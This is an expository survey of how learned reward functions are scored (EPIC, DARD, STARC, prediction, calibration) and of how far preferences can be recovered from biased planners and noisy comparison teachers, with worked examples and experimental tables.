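Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a maze task, where four algorithms learned reward functions from simulated data generated with the true one. They computed each learned function's EPIC distance from the true function on steps sampled from random movement. The distance was 0.04 for an algorithm that learned from reward labels, 0.07 for one that learned from comparisons, and 0.57 and 0.78 for two versions of an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm. Policies trained on the first two learned functions earned about −5.5 under the true reward, close to the −5.2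 of a policy trained on the true reward itself, whereas policies trained on the other two earned −27 and −31. The first two also did better than the other two in a second maze with the wall moved.

Another reward function, Mirage, was designed to make the method fail. It equals the true reward except near one spot, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. Random movement rarely reaches that spot, so the measured distance between the two rewards was only 0.02, but a policy trained on Mirage scored about −30. Mixing random movement with expert play covered more of the maze and raised the distance to 0.40.

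Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) object in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on steps outside their training data, where those rewards are inaccurate. Their own distance, DARD, accounts for how the environment moves from state to state. Skalse and colleagues reply that steps impossible in the environment can still affect DARD, and propose a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison).

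Suppose an agent choosing among three drinks has true utilities of 2 for tea, 1 for coffee and 0 for water, and an algorithm returns 50, 30 and 10.

1. Remove differences that don't matter. Subtracting the utility of water from each set gives 2, 1, 0 and 40, 20, 0.
2. Divide each set by its size, here the square root of the sum of squares. Both become 0.89, 0.45, 0.
3. Measure the distance between the results, which is 0.

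An algorithm that swapped the utilities of tea and coffee would have a distance of 0.63, and one that reversed all the preferences would have the maximum distance of 2.

For behaviour over time, step 1 must remove potential shaping. It must also remove differences in how a reward is spread over chance outcomes, since a coin toss that pays 10 for heads and nothing for tails is worth the same on average as one that pays 5 either way. One method starts from a fixed policy, such as acting at random, and computes V(s), the total reward the agent can expect from state s under that policy. It then replaces each reward with the average of

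$$R(s,a,s') - V(s) + \gamma V(s')$$

over the states the action might lead to. This is how much better or worse the action is than what the fixed policy would have achieved.

A STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove that a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. This loss is the most true reward an agent could give up by switching to a policy that the inferred reward ranks at least as high as its current one, measured as a share of the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies. EPIC gives no such guarantee. Its limit on the loss depends on the overall size of the rewards, which can be large even when the best and worst policies earn almost the same.

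The two distances serve partly different purposes, though. Gleave and colleagues wanted a measure that would hold in unspecified environments, and they point out that no distance can guarantee a minimum loss in all of them. For example, if the next state is random whatever the agent does, even a completely wrong reward function causes no loss. STARC's guarantee is stronger because it fixes the environment.

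In 49,152 comparisons between reward functions in small random environments, EPIC and DARD each had a correlation of 0.78 with the loss, and a comparable STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86. Estimates in larger environments are less reliable. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, when the real distance was 0. They suspect that random errors added up instead of cancelling. The estimates still put the reward functions in the expected order, with the exact opposite of the true reward furthest away at 1.71.

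### Reward earned, prediction and calibration

The older way to score an inferred reward is to train a policy on it and measure how much true reward that policy earns. This directly measures how well a program would do if it acted on the inferred reward. But Gleave and colleagues note that training takes a lot of computation and can fail even when the inferred reward is correct. The result also applies only to the environment tested. If a user ranks three options A, B, C and the algorithm learns the ranking A, C, B, the policy will go to A and get a full score. If A later becomes unreachable, the policy will go to C, the user's last choice.

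The experimenter can also check whether the output predicts what the test agent does in new environments. Unlike scoring by reward earned, this requires a choice model to turn the inferred preferences into predicted actions. It works for any output that implies a choice, including a separate function for each context.

Calibration applies to outputs that state their uncertainty. An algorithm is calibrated if the conclusions it assigns 80% confidence are true 80% of the time, which the experimenter can check by running it on many test agents. This check can expose misspecification. When the tea drinker misreports 10% of its choices, an algorithm that assumes accurate reports will, after 10,000 choices, typically give a 95% range for the utility gap of about 0.73 to 0.82. Over many such agents, the true gap of 1 would almost never fall within the range. But a calibrated algorithm can still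 be useless. If half the agents prefer tea, an algorithm that assigns every agent a 50% chance of preferring tea is calibrated, but it doesn't help tell which agents do.

Compatible sets have the same weakness, because the set of all possible functions always contains the true one. Kim and colleagues therefore use a stricter measure. For each function in the returned set, they compute how far the truly best policy's total falls below the highest possible total under that function, and they take the largest shortfall. The constant function still has a shortfall of zero, so they need separate steps to avoid selecting it. A partial ordering needs two scores, one for how many of its rankings are right and one for how many pairs it ranks.

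### Perfect prediction, wrong preferences

Suppose a test agent must file a tax form on day 1, 2 or 3. Filing has a value of −3 on day 1, −4 on day 2 and −5 on day 3, because it takes more effort as the paperwork piles up. The experimenter gives the agent no other preferences, but does give it a bias. Whenever the agent decides, it counts everything after today at half its value, and it expects to file tomorrow if it doesn't file now. On day 1 it compares −3 with half of −4 and waits. On day 2 it compares −4 with half of −5 and waits again. On day 3 it has to file.

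Suppose an algorithm is given the effort costs and assumes that the agent plans perfectly and weights all three days equally. It accounts for the waiting by adding a reward of 2 for each day the form stays unfiled.

| | File on day 1 | File on day 2 | File on day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True total | −3 | −4 | −5 |
| Inferred total | −3 | −2 | −1 |

The algorithm correctly predicts that the agent will wait until day 3. It will also be right about any similar task whose effort starts above 1 and rises by 1 each day, so it could score 100% on thousands of new tasks. But the preferences it infers among the filing days are the reverse of the agent's. The distance between the two, calculated as it was for the drinks, is 2, the maximum. A program that acted on the inferred reward would file on day 3 and earn −5, the worst possible result.

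A different kind of new environment would reveal the mistake. Suppose that on day 0 the agent can make a binding appointment to file on any of the three days. All three days are in the future, so the agent halves all three costs and picks day 1, whereas the algorithm predicts day 3. How well prediction tests preferences therefore depends on the range of environments used, and an experimenter who hasn't thought of the bias may not think to include the appointment.

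Other agents pose the same problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* shows that, under a standard version of Boltzmann choice for sequences of actions, a reward equal to the logarithm of each action's probability reproduces any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring. If the procrastinator waited with 95% probability each day, the reward would be −0.05 for waiting and −3.00 for filing. These rewards would fit the behaviour perfectly whether the cause was a bias or a taste.

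A less specific output could have avoided the error. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the compatible set to pairs of a reward function and a planning horizon, for cases where the agent's horizon is unknown. For the procrastinator, such a set could include a liking for delay paired with a long horizon, and a dislike of effort paired with a short one. Returning both pairs would leave open which explanation is correct, instead of concluding that the procrastinator likes delay.

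### Matching the score to the use

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general criterion. Ambiguity about the reward is harmless if every reward function that fits the data gives the same answer for the intended use. A tax office that wants to predict when people will file can therefore score an algorithm on its predictions, unless it plans to change the rules in a way that would make those functions predict different filing times.

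If a program will act on the inferred reward in one known environment, the most relevant score is the true reward it earns there. A STARC distance can help show whether a bad result came from the inferred reward or from the program's training. If the environment may change, EPIC with a broad sample of steps is more informative than a trial in the original environment. If the algorithm has to decide when to act and when to ask the agent first, it needs calibrated uncertainty, because overconfidence would lead it to act without asking.

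All of these scores except prediction need a fact about what the agent prefers, and a disputed-answer test doesn't supply one. In year 1, the acting part of Wei Dai's agent preferred the anonymous proof and the hidden part preferred the popular lecture. If an algorithm returns the acting part's utilities, its distance is 0 if the experimenter uses the acting part's preferences as the truth and 2 if the experimenter uses the hidden part's.

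Calibration has the same problem, because the experimenter can't mark "the agent prefers the proof" true or false without first settling the dispute. The experimenter can still score how well the algorithm predicts the agent's actions and whether it has recovered each part's utilities, since nobody disputes those. Reporting the output's distance from each candidate answer would also show which view of preference it fits best, though not whether that view is right.

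## Can preferences be recovered from the actions of a biased planner?

The tax agent had one particular planning flaw, and an algorithm that assumed it planned well inferred the opposite of its preferences. Researchers have run similar tests on agents with many kinds of planning flaw. Algorithms given a rough description of an agent's flaw can often recover much of its preferences, but attempts to learn the flaw from the agent's behaviour have had mixed results.

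### A choice that reverses with time

Hyperbolic discounting, which appears in several of these tests, gives extra weight to rewards in the near future. A simple agent with this flaw could value a reward at

$$\text{value} = \frac{\text{reward}}{1 + \text{delay}}$$

with the delay in days. Suppose it can have 10 on day 5 or 15 on day 7, but not both.

| Day of judgement | 10 on day 5 | 15 on day 7 | Preferred |
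|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10/6 = 1.67 | 15/8 = 1.88 | 15 |
| 2 | 10/4 = 2.50 | 15/6 = 2.50 | Neither |
| 5 | 10/1 = 10 | 15/3 = 5 | 10 |

The agent at first prefers to wait, but takes the 10 when day 5 arrives. An agent that discounts exponentially, by a fixed factor γ per day, never reverses like this, because on any day it prefers the later reward if 15γ² is more than 10.

Suppose an algorithm assumes a perfect planner with no discounting. If it is given the earlier reward's value of 10 and only the agent's choice on day 5, it will infer that the later reward is worth at most 10 to the agent, when the true value is 15. Assuming exponential discounting with a γ of 0.95 instead raises this upper bound only to 11.1.

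If the agent is also observed on day 0, the algorithm has one choice of each reward. If it assumes Boltzmann choice without discounting, it will estimate that the two rewards are worth the same and attribute the reversal to noise. It will then predict a 50% chance of each choice on any day, although the agent's choice on each day is completely predictable.

Treating 15 as the right answer assumes that the discounting is a flaw in the agent's planning. Someone could object that the impatience is part of what the agent wants, in which case this would be a disputed-answer test. The experiments in this section mostly avoid the issue by stipulating the reward function and counting everything else as bias.

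Agents with this flaw also differ in whether they foresee the reversal. On day 0, a naive agent expects its current preference to hold on day 5, so it plans to wait but then takes the 10. A sophisticated agent knows in advance that it will take the 10. Canceling the day 5 offer ahead of time would raise the value of its prospects from 1.67 to 1.88, so it would give up as much as about 0.21 to do so. A naive agent or a consistent planner would give up nothing, because neither sees a benefit in removing its own options. An algorithm that assumes consistency would have to treat the sophisticated agent's choice as noise or as a preference for giving up reward.

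### Building flaws into a planner

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote naive and sophisticated hyperbolic agents as short programs. To evaluate an action, each program simulates the choices the agent will make afterwards. The programs differ only in how they count delays in this simulation. The naive version counts them from the present, while the sophisticated version resets the delay to zero at each future choice, because the agent will count delays from that point when it makes the choice.

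The agents move one square at a time on a small map, called a gridworld, that has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Alice, a naive agent, takes the shortest route towards the café but goes into a donut shop on the way. Beth, a sophisticated agent, takes a longer route to the café to avoid the temptation. A consistent planner with either preference would not do what Alice did. If she most wanted a donut, she would have gone to the other branch, which was closer, and if she most wanted the café, she would have kept going.

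Evans and colleagues also gave agents false beliefs. A belief here is a probability distribution over the ways the world might be, which the agent updates by Bayes' rule as it sees more. An agent that wrongly believes the noodle shop is open may walk there, find it closed and settle for the café.

Researchers can produce other flaws by altering the Bellman equation, which planning programs use to work out how good each situation is:

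$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\,\big]$$

The value V of a state s is the most discounted reward the agent can expect from that state on. For each action a, the program adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state s′ and averages this sum over the states that might follow. It then sets V(s) to the highest average and repeats the process until the values converge. Chan and colleagues changed one part of this calculation at a time.

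| Flaw | Change to the equation | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | Repeat the calculation only h times | It ignores rewards more than h steps away |
| Over- or underconfidence | Raise each probability to the power n, then rescale | With n above 1, likely outcomes seem more certain; with n below 1, less |
| Optimism or pessimism | Multiply each probability by e^(ω × value of the outcome), then rescale | With ω above 0, good outcomes seem more likely; with ω below 0, bad ones do |
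| Loss aversion | Shrink gains and losses logarithmically, then multiply losses by c | With a large c, it mostly tries to avoid losses |
| Focus on peaks | Replace the sum of rewards with the largest one | It pursues the best single moment |

Suppose a robot moves in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. With n = 2, it plans as if it would move in the intended direction 97% of the time, and with n = 0.1, only 38%. The overconfident robot would take a short path along the edge of a pit, while the underconfident one would make a long detour.

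### Inferring the flaw together with the preferences

The algorithm of Evans and colleagues considers many possible agents. Each has a set of utilities, a set of beliefs, a noise level, a discount strength and a type (naive, sophisticated or not discounting at all). The algorithm starts with a uniform distribution over each component, then raises the probability of agents likely to take the observed walk.

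From Alice's walk, the algorithm infers that she is either very noisy or naive. If she is naive, the café must be worth more to her than the donut shop, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not so much more that she could have resisted the donuts. If the noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, her walk has an additional explanation, since she may have been heading there without knowing it was closed.

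In another case, the algorithm is given three trips by one agent, two ending at the donut shop and one at the café by Beth's roundabout route. It assigns a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, because the detour looks like an effort to avoid temptation. A version that doesn't allow for time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers donuts and treats the café trip as noise.

Evans and colleagues checked these conclusions against human judges instead of a hidden specification. Of 50 people who saw the three trips, 27 (54%) thought the agent preferred the café, which is too close to half to show that most people would agree. Another 120 people rated explanations of walks like Alice's and Beth's, and they rated giving in to temptation and avoiding it highest. But they already knew that the agent had accurate beliefs, and they had watched it choose the café twice.

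Another 71 people wrote their own explanations without that background. More of them mentioned false beliefs or ordinary preferences than temptation. The algorithm's three highest-scoring explanations, out of four, matched theirs.

Agreement with human judges suggests that the algorithm's reasoning is sensible, but the judges and the algorithm could make the same mistake. Evans and colleagues named finding a better standard as a priority for future work. Their algorithm also requires someone to include the planner's actual flaw among the candidates it considers.

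### Learning the flaw from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to remove that requirement in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They describe a student who misses a deadline after underestimating how long a paper would take. An algorithm that accounts only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and a program acting on this inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

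They replaced the hand-written planner with a neural network whose structure imitates the Bellman calculation but whose details are adjustable. Given rewards and behaviour, training can fit the planner. Given a planner and behaviour, it can fit the rewards. Fitting both with no further assumptions can't work, because an agent that maximises a reward behaves exactly like one that minimises its negative. Shah and colleagues therefore tried two assumptions:

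- The algorithm knows the agent's rewards in some tasks. It learns the planner from those and then infers the rewards in the others.
- The agent is close to optimal. The algorithm first trains the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusts the planner and rewards together to fit the agent.

The agents moved around random 14 × 14 gridworlds in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Each algorithm received 8,000 demonstrations, and the version with known rewards was given the rewards for 7,000 of them. The table shows the true reward a perfect planner earns when it uses the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. Two columns use the same network but train it on an assumed agent, which is optimal in one column and Boltzmann in the other. The last column replaces the network with an exact planner that assumes a near-optimal agent.

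| Agent | Assume optimal | Assume Boltzmann | Learn, some rewards known | Learn, no rewards known | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Sophisticated | 87.5 | 77.1 | 91.8 | 87.9 | 96.7 |
| Short horizon | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Underconfident | 88.0 | 74.7 | 86.7 | 88.5 | 98.9 |
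| Noisy, otherwise optimal | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Noisy naive | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Noisy sophisticated | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 | 77.0 | 48.0 |
| Noisy short horizon | 77.7 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 83.4 |
| Noisy overconfident | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
| Noisy underconfident | 86.7 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| **Average** | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

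Both learning methods averaged higher than either fixed assumption. But for the six agents without noise, assuming optimality and learning with some known rewards both averaged 86.6%, so most of the advantage of learning came from adapting to noise, which isn't a systematic bias. The clearest exceptions are the noisy naive and noisy sophisticated agents, for which learning with some known rewards scored over 98% and assuming Boltzmann choice scored under 78%.

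Shah and colleagues concluded that using a neural network as the planner hurt performance far more than learning the flaw helped. They compared the exact planner's 98.1% on the optimal agent with about 87% for the learning methods. The table supports their conclusion for agents without noise, where the exact planner averaged 95.8% despite usually assuming the wrong agent. But with noise, it averaged only 48.1%, far below both learning methods.

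Programs with wrong assumptions could still score well. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is partly because an agent that eventually reaches the best square reveals where that square is, and a program can then do almost perfectly by going there and staying.

Each algorithm was also tested on how well it predicted the agent's moves after the walls had changed. A version that fitted the planner and rewards together, without first training the network on a perfect planner, predicted 72% of the optimal agent's moves, more than any other algorithm, but its inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum. The exact planner predicted 26% of the moves, and its inferred rewards earned 98.1%. High accuracy is difficult because several moves are often equally good, but the ordering of these two algorithms shows that predictive accuracy can be a very poor measure of how well an algorithm has inferred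 preferences.

### When a flaw makes preferences easier to infer

Chan and colleagues asked how much an algorithm could learn about an agent's preferences if it knew the agent's flaw exactly. They compared eight kinds of irrationality, and seven of them had some setting at which the algorithm could learn more than it could from a perfectly rational agent. They had expected perfectly rational agents to be the easiest to learn from.

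Chan and colleagues' main test used 20 random environments with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The algorithm observed up to 30 steps and calculated the exact probability of each reward function. Its score was the log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the true function, so lower is better. Optimism at ω = 3.16 gave the best result, followed by n = 0.1, which makes an agent badly underestimate its control, and then Boltzmann choice with β = 10. Loss aversion was the only flaw that never improved inference. This ranking uses each flaw's best setting, though, and many other settings made inference harder.

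A planner's bias helps an observer recover its preferences when the bias makes its behaviour depend more on the reward. In one 5 × 5 gridworld, a reward of 4 lies beyond a hole in the ice and a smaller reward, worth 0 or 1, lies nearby. A rational agent goes around the hole to the larger reward in either case, so an observer can't tell from its route what the smaller one is worth. An agent that plans only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward only if it is worth 1. Similarly, a rational agent that prefers tea to coffee chooses tea every time, whether the utility gap is 0.1 or 10. A Boltzmann agent with the same preference picks coffee more often when the gap is smaller, so an observer can estimate the gap from its choices.

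The same thing happened with a simulated car merging into traffic, with four possible reward functions. With no data, the log loss would be ln 4, or 1.386. For a car that planned seven steps ahead, the loss after inference was 1.383. The algorithm had learned almost nothing, because the car merged in much the same way under all four functions. For a car that planned three steps ahead, the loss fell to 0.690, because the car drove off the road to overtake when the reward for speed was high enough. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, though they had not tried this with people.

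### How accurate does the choice model have to be?

These gains depend on an accurate model of the agent's flaw. When Chan and colleagues made the algorithm assume Boltzmann choice for every agent, the losses were much larger than any difference between the flaws. In the gridworld, for example, the algorithm would take a short-sighted agent's trip to the nearest reward as evidence that the agent placed little value on the one it couldn't see. Such errors can be worse than ignoring the data. An algorithm that ignores the data gives each of the 64 reward functions a probability of 1/64, for a log loss of 4.16. One that misreads the agent and gives the true function a probability of 1/1,000 has a loss of 6.91.

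However, an approximately correct model was often enough. The algorithm usually beat the Boltzmann assumption if it assumed the agent had the right kind of flaw but got the strength wrong. It also did better when it modelled an agent with a fixed horizon as one that discounted the future too steeply, or the reverse.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) looks for a general relationship between error in the choice model and error in the inferred reward. It measures the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the logarithm of the ratio of an action's probability under the agent's true policy to its probability under the assumed one, averaged over the agent's actions.

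The first result is negative. When actions can vary continuously, an agent can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model and still lead the algorithm to infer a badly wrong reward. Suppose an agent picks a number between 0 and 1, and a high pick normally indicates a taste for high numbers. Suppose also that agents with a taste for low numbers have a sharp spike of probability at 0.9. If the spike is narrow enough, it hardly changes their overall behaviour, so the ordinary model still looks accurate. But if the agent picks 0.9, the algorithm infers a taste for high numbers, even though that pick is now much better evidence of a taste for low numbers.

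Hong and colleagues consider such spikes unlikely in practice, since someone has to place them exactly where the data will fall. They rule them out by assuming that policies are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further can't make vanilla more attractive again. The expected squared error in the reward parameters is then at most

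$$\frac{2}{c} \times \text{average divergence}$$

where c measures how strongly the assumption holds. With c = 1 and an average divergence of 0.02, for example, the bound on the squared error is 0.04, which corresponds to a typical error of at most 0.2. Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation problem in which the assumption fails.

The guarantee depends on the error in predicted behaviour, and a small mistake about the planner's psychology can make that error large. Hong and colleagues bound the divergence caused by assuming the wrong discount factor, but the bound can be very loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed factor of 0.9 and a true one of 0.8, it allows a divergence of 40. The squared reward error is then at most 80/c, which is useless for a reward parameter between 0 and 1 unless c is above 80.

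The experiments were more encouraging than this arithmetic. In three gridworlds, the simulated agents were short-sighted or overconfident, and the unknown was the value of a distant goal. In Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad, the agents misjudged the engine's power or hadn't finished learning to fly, and the unknown was the pad's location. In every case, when the divergence was small, the error in the inferred reward was also small.

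Hong and colleagues also collected games from ten people, who tended to crash because they didn't allow for gravity, and trained a policy to imitate them. As the researchers blended more of this policy into the assumed model, their estimate of the pad's location improved. The blending moved the model directly towards the policy that had generated the data, whereas real improvements to a choice model could correct one error and introduce another. The experiments also estimated only one number at a time.

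The two sets of results are compatible. Treating a short-sighted agent as a Boltzmann agent can cause large errors in predicted behaviour, and Chan and colleagues found that it led to large losses. Modelling the right flaw at the wrong strength often causes smaller errors, and the losses were often smaller too.

### Where the problem stands in 2026

Most work still assumes rational planning with some noise (survey by Rawat and Rust, August 2026), but some researchers have added more realistic flaws. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) simulates drivers who notice only some of the objects around them. Before setting off, each driver chooses which objects to keep in mind, weighing how well it would drive against the effort of remembering more of them. It is also biased towards or against noticing certain kinds of object.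 It then plans perfectly, as though only the chosen objects existed.

Each of 1,000 such drivers had random biases about ice, traffic cones and parked cars, and made 125 recorded trips on small grids. The algorithm recovered the biases about ice and cones well, and the bias about parked cars less accurately. The penalty for hitting a parked car was 100, compared with 10 for a cone, so drivers had good reason to notice parked cars whatever their bias. In a more realistic simulator, with ten scenes from recorded traffic, the algorithm recovered the biases of 215 drivers from 12 minutes of driving each.

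Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could explain one driver's neglect of ice as a preference. They gave the algorithm the true rewards and let it adjust the noise, the discounting and an added bonus for driving on ice. The driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, but the best-fitting model mostly crossed only the first and sometimes failed to reach its destination. So although a wrong choice model yielded a false preference that fit the tax agent's behavior, it doesn't always do so, and a poor fit can be a sign that something is wrong.

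But their own algorithm is given the rewards and infers the bias, so it does not recover preferences. They leave inferring both together to future work. The algorithm is also given the three biases a driver might have, and they have yet to validate it on human driving.

Robotics research has moved in a similar direction. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) infers a demonstrator's intention as a short program. It models the demonstrator as a planner with limited rationality, both in choosing the steps of a task and in carrying out each movement. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) drops the assumption that a person attends to the same features in every demonstration. It estimates one reward function for all the demonstrations but fits separate rationality constants to the initial demonstrations and to a later set that targets particular features.

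Kim and colleagues' method intersects the sets of rewards compatible with each demonstrator's behaviour. It needs a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal, but no model of their flaws. They tested it on a 20 × 20 gridworld with 20 hidden shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew one shortcut and otherwise walked as if there were none, so nobody was close to optimal. The score was how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the inferred reward, so lower is better. It fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with all 20. The score for a standard method that assumes Boltzmann choice barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method fits all the walks together and any given shortcut appears in few of them.

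In a second experiment, they trained a small language model to score answers to arithmetic problems that required five software tools. Each of five demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. The trained model preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The Boltzmann-based method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

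Both experiments suit the method because each demonstrator's gaps in knowledge are covered by another's skill. A flaw that all the demonstrators share is harder to handle. Suppose the hyperbolic agent takes 10 on day 5, and the algorithm is told that this choice may be up to 5 worse than the alternative. The algorithm can infer that the later reward is worth at most 15, which is true but doesn't rule out that it is worth nothing. Twenty more agents with the same flaw would not narrow the range. If another agent with the same preferences chose the later reward, and its choices were never more than 1 worse than the best option, the algorithm could infer that the later reward is worth at least 9. The range would then be 9 to 15, which still doesn't settle whether the agents prefer the later reward to the earlier one.

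## Can preferences be recovered from inconsistent comparisons?

An algorithm can also ask the agent directly which of two options it prefers. The answers may still contradict each other because the agent makes mistakes, because its preferences change with a context that the algorithm can't observe, or because its preferences run in a circle, as the stamp collector's do. Random mistakes are the easiest to handle because they tend to cancel out over many answers. The other inconsistencies don't cancel out, and an algorithm that treats them as random mistakes can infer a ranking that the agent doesn't have.

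### Teachers with one fault each

In the B-Pref benchmark, Lee and colleagues train simulated robots on a simulated teacher's comparisons of short clips. The teacher follows Boltzmann choice, and the utility of clip i to it is

$$G_i = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_{i,t}$$

where r is the reward at step t of clip i, and H is the number of steps in a clip. With γ = 1, G is simply the clip's total reward. With a lower γ, the early steps of the clip count for less, because this teacher remembers the end best. Each teacher departs from the perfect one in a single way.

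| Teacher | How it answers | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Picks the clip with the higher total | β → ∞, γ = 1 |
| Noisy | Usually picks the clip with the higher total, but less reliably when the totals are close | β = 1, γ = 1 |
| Mistaken | Finds the clip with the higher total, then reports the other one with probability ε | ε = 0.1 |
| Short-sighted | Picks the clip with the higher G | β → ∞, γ = 0.9 |
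| Skipping | Gives no answer if both totals are below a threshold | Threshold δ_skip |
| Indifferent | Reports a tie if the totals differ by less than a threshold | Threshold δ_equal |

Each threshold is a tenth of what the robot currently earns in an average clip, so both rise as the robot improves. If the robot earns 500 in a 1,000-step episode and a clip lasts 50 steps, the robot averages 25 per clip and each threshold is 2.5.

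The short-sighted teacher can prefer a much worse clip. Suppose that in clip 1 the robot walks for 40 steps, earning 1 per step, then falls and earns nothing for the last 10. In clip 2 it lies on the ground for 40 steps, then walks for 10. The totals are 40 and 10. But with γ = 0.9, the weights on the first 40 steps add up to 3.4 and those on the last 10 add up to 6.5, so the teacher always prefers clip 2, which has a quarter of the reward. The weights can change the order only when the quality of the movement changes partway through a clip.

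The benchmark has four tasks. A two-legged robot and a four-legged robot learn to walk, and a robot arm learns to press a button and sweep an object into a hole. The algorithm picks pairs of clips and asks the teacher to compare them. A neural network then learns rewards that make the answers likely under Boltzmann choice. The robot trains on those rewards, and the process repeats.

Lee and colleagues compared two such algorithms. PrefPPO, their version of a method that Christiano and colleagues published in 2017, trains only on the robot's latest experience. PEBBLE, which three of the four B-Pref researchers had developed, also reuses old experience and rescores it whenever the learned reward changes. Neither algorithm receives information about the teacher's fault.

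The score is the true reward the robot ends up earning, divided by what it earns when trained directly on the true reward. The arm tasks use the success rate instead. Comparing an algorithm's scores across the teachers measures its robustness.

PEBBLE beat PrefPPO in most of the environments, with large gains on the arm tasks. Both algorithms did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and indifferent teachers, but often did badly with the noisy and mistaken ones. The noisy teacher answers in the way the algorithms assume, so misspecification probably doesn't explain the poor results with that teacher. A limited number of noisy answers may contain too little information.

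The mistaken teacher does violate the assumption. Under Boltzmann choice with β = 1, a teacher would prefer a clip that was worse by 10 only about once in 22,000 comparisons, but the mistaken teacher does so once in ten. The network may have to distort its rewards considerably to make those answers likely. Lee and colleagues tried treating every answer as only 95% certain, but this helped very little.

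On the four-legged robot, the skipping and indifferent teachers were more useful than the perfect one. The perfect teacher must pick a winner even when two clips are almost equally good, which may be less informative than calling a tie. Asking about pairs on which several copies of the reward network disagreed also helped, even though the indifferent teacher judged more of those pairs to be ties.

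Like other scores based on reward earned, these don't show whether the learned rewards would still work in an environment with different dynamics or starting positions, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge they didn't explore. All six teachers also judge a clip by the rewards in it, which may not be how people judge behaviour.

### When errors depend on the options

The mistaken teacher is as likely to err on an obvious comparison as on a difficult one. People are presumably more likely to err when two clips look alike. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, built teachers whose errors depend on the clips:

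- **Similarity noise** makes errors more likely when the clips are alike. In one version the probability of an error is 1 divided by the squared distance between the clips, up to a maximum of 1. Another version first compresses each clip with a neural network and measures the distance between the results.
- **Magnitude noise** depends on how far the clips differ in the size of some feature, such as the forces at the robot's joints. Violent movements can make a clip hard to judge.
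- **Margin noise** reverses the answers for the pairs whose total rewards are closest according to the network being trained. The affected pairs change as the network learns.
- **Hybrid noise** scores each pair by a weighted mix of margin noise and one of the others, then reverses the answers with the highest scores.

The researchers set the overall share of wrong answers at 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. They compared each type of error with uniform noise, which reverses the same share of answers at random.

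In their main test, they evaluated RIME, an algorithm that Cheng and colleagues designed in 2024 to remove uniform errors. RIME compares each answer with the network's prediction, keeps answers that fit the prediction, and reverses those that strongly conflict with it.

Suppose the network gives clip 1 a 95% chance of being preferred. RIME's measure of conflict is then −ln 0.95, or 0.05, if the teacher answers "clip 1", and −ln 0.05, or 3.0, if it answers "clip 2", so a wrong answer is easy to detect. If the network gives clip 1 only a 55% chance, the two values are 0.60 and 0.80, and wrong answers are hard to distinguish from right ones. RIME can catch many of the errors caused by uniform noise because that noise affects both kinds of pair. Margin noise affects only pairs like the second, where errors are hard to detect.

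Repeating a question wouldn't help under margin noise, because the teacher gives the wrong answer every time as long as the pair stays among the closest. A Boltzmann teacher is right slightly more than half the time on a near-tie, so enough answers would reveal the better clip.

The table shows the average true reward that two of the simulated robots earned after training with RIME. The cheetah learns to run and the walker learns to walk.

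| Type of noise | Cheetah, 10% wrong | Cheetah, 40% wrong | Walker, 10% wrong | Walker, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 652 | 309 | 848 | 120 |
| Similarity (direct distance) | 585 | 270 | 777 | 360 |
| Magnitude | 642 | 114 | 905 | 271 |
| Margin | 550 | 2 | 918 | 113 |
| Hybrid of similarity and margin | 562 | 0 | 762 | 170 |

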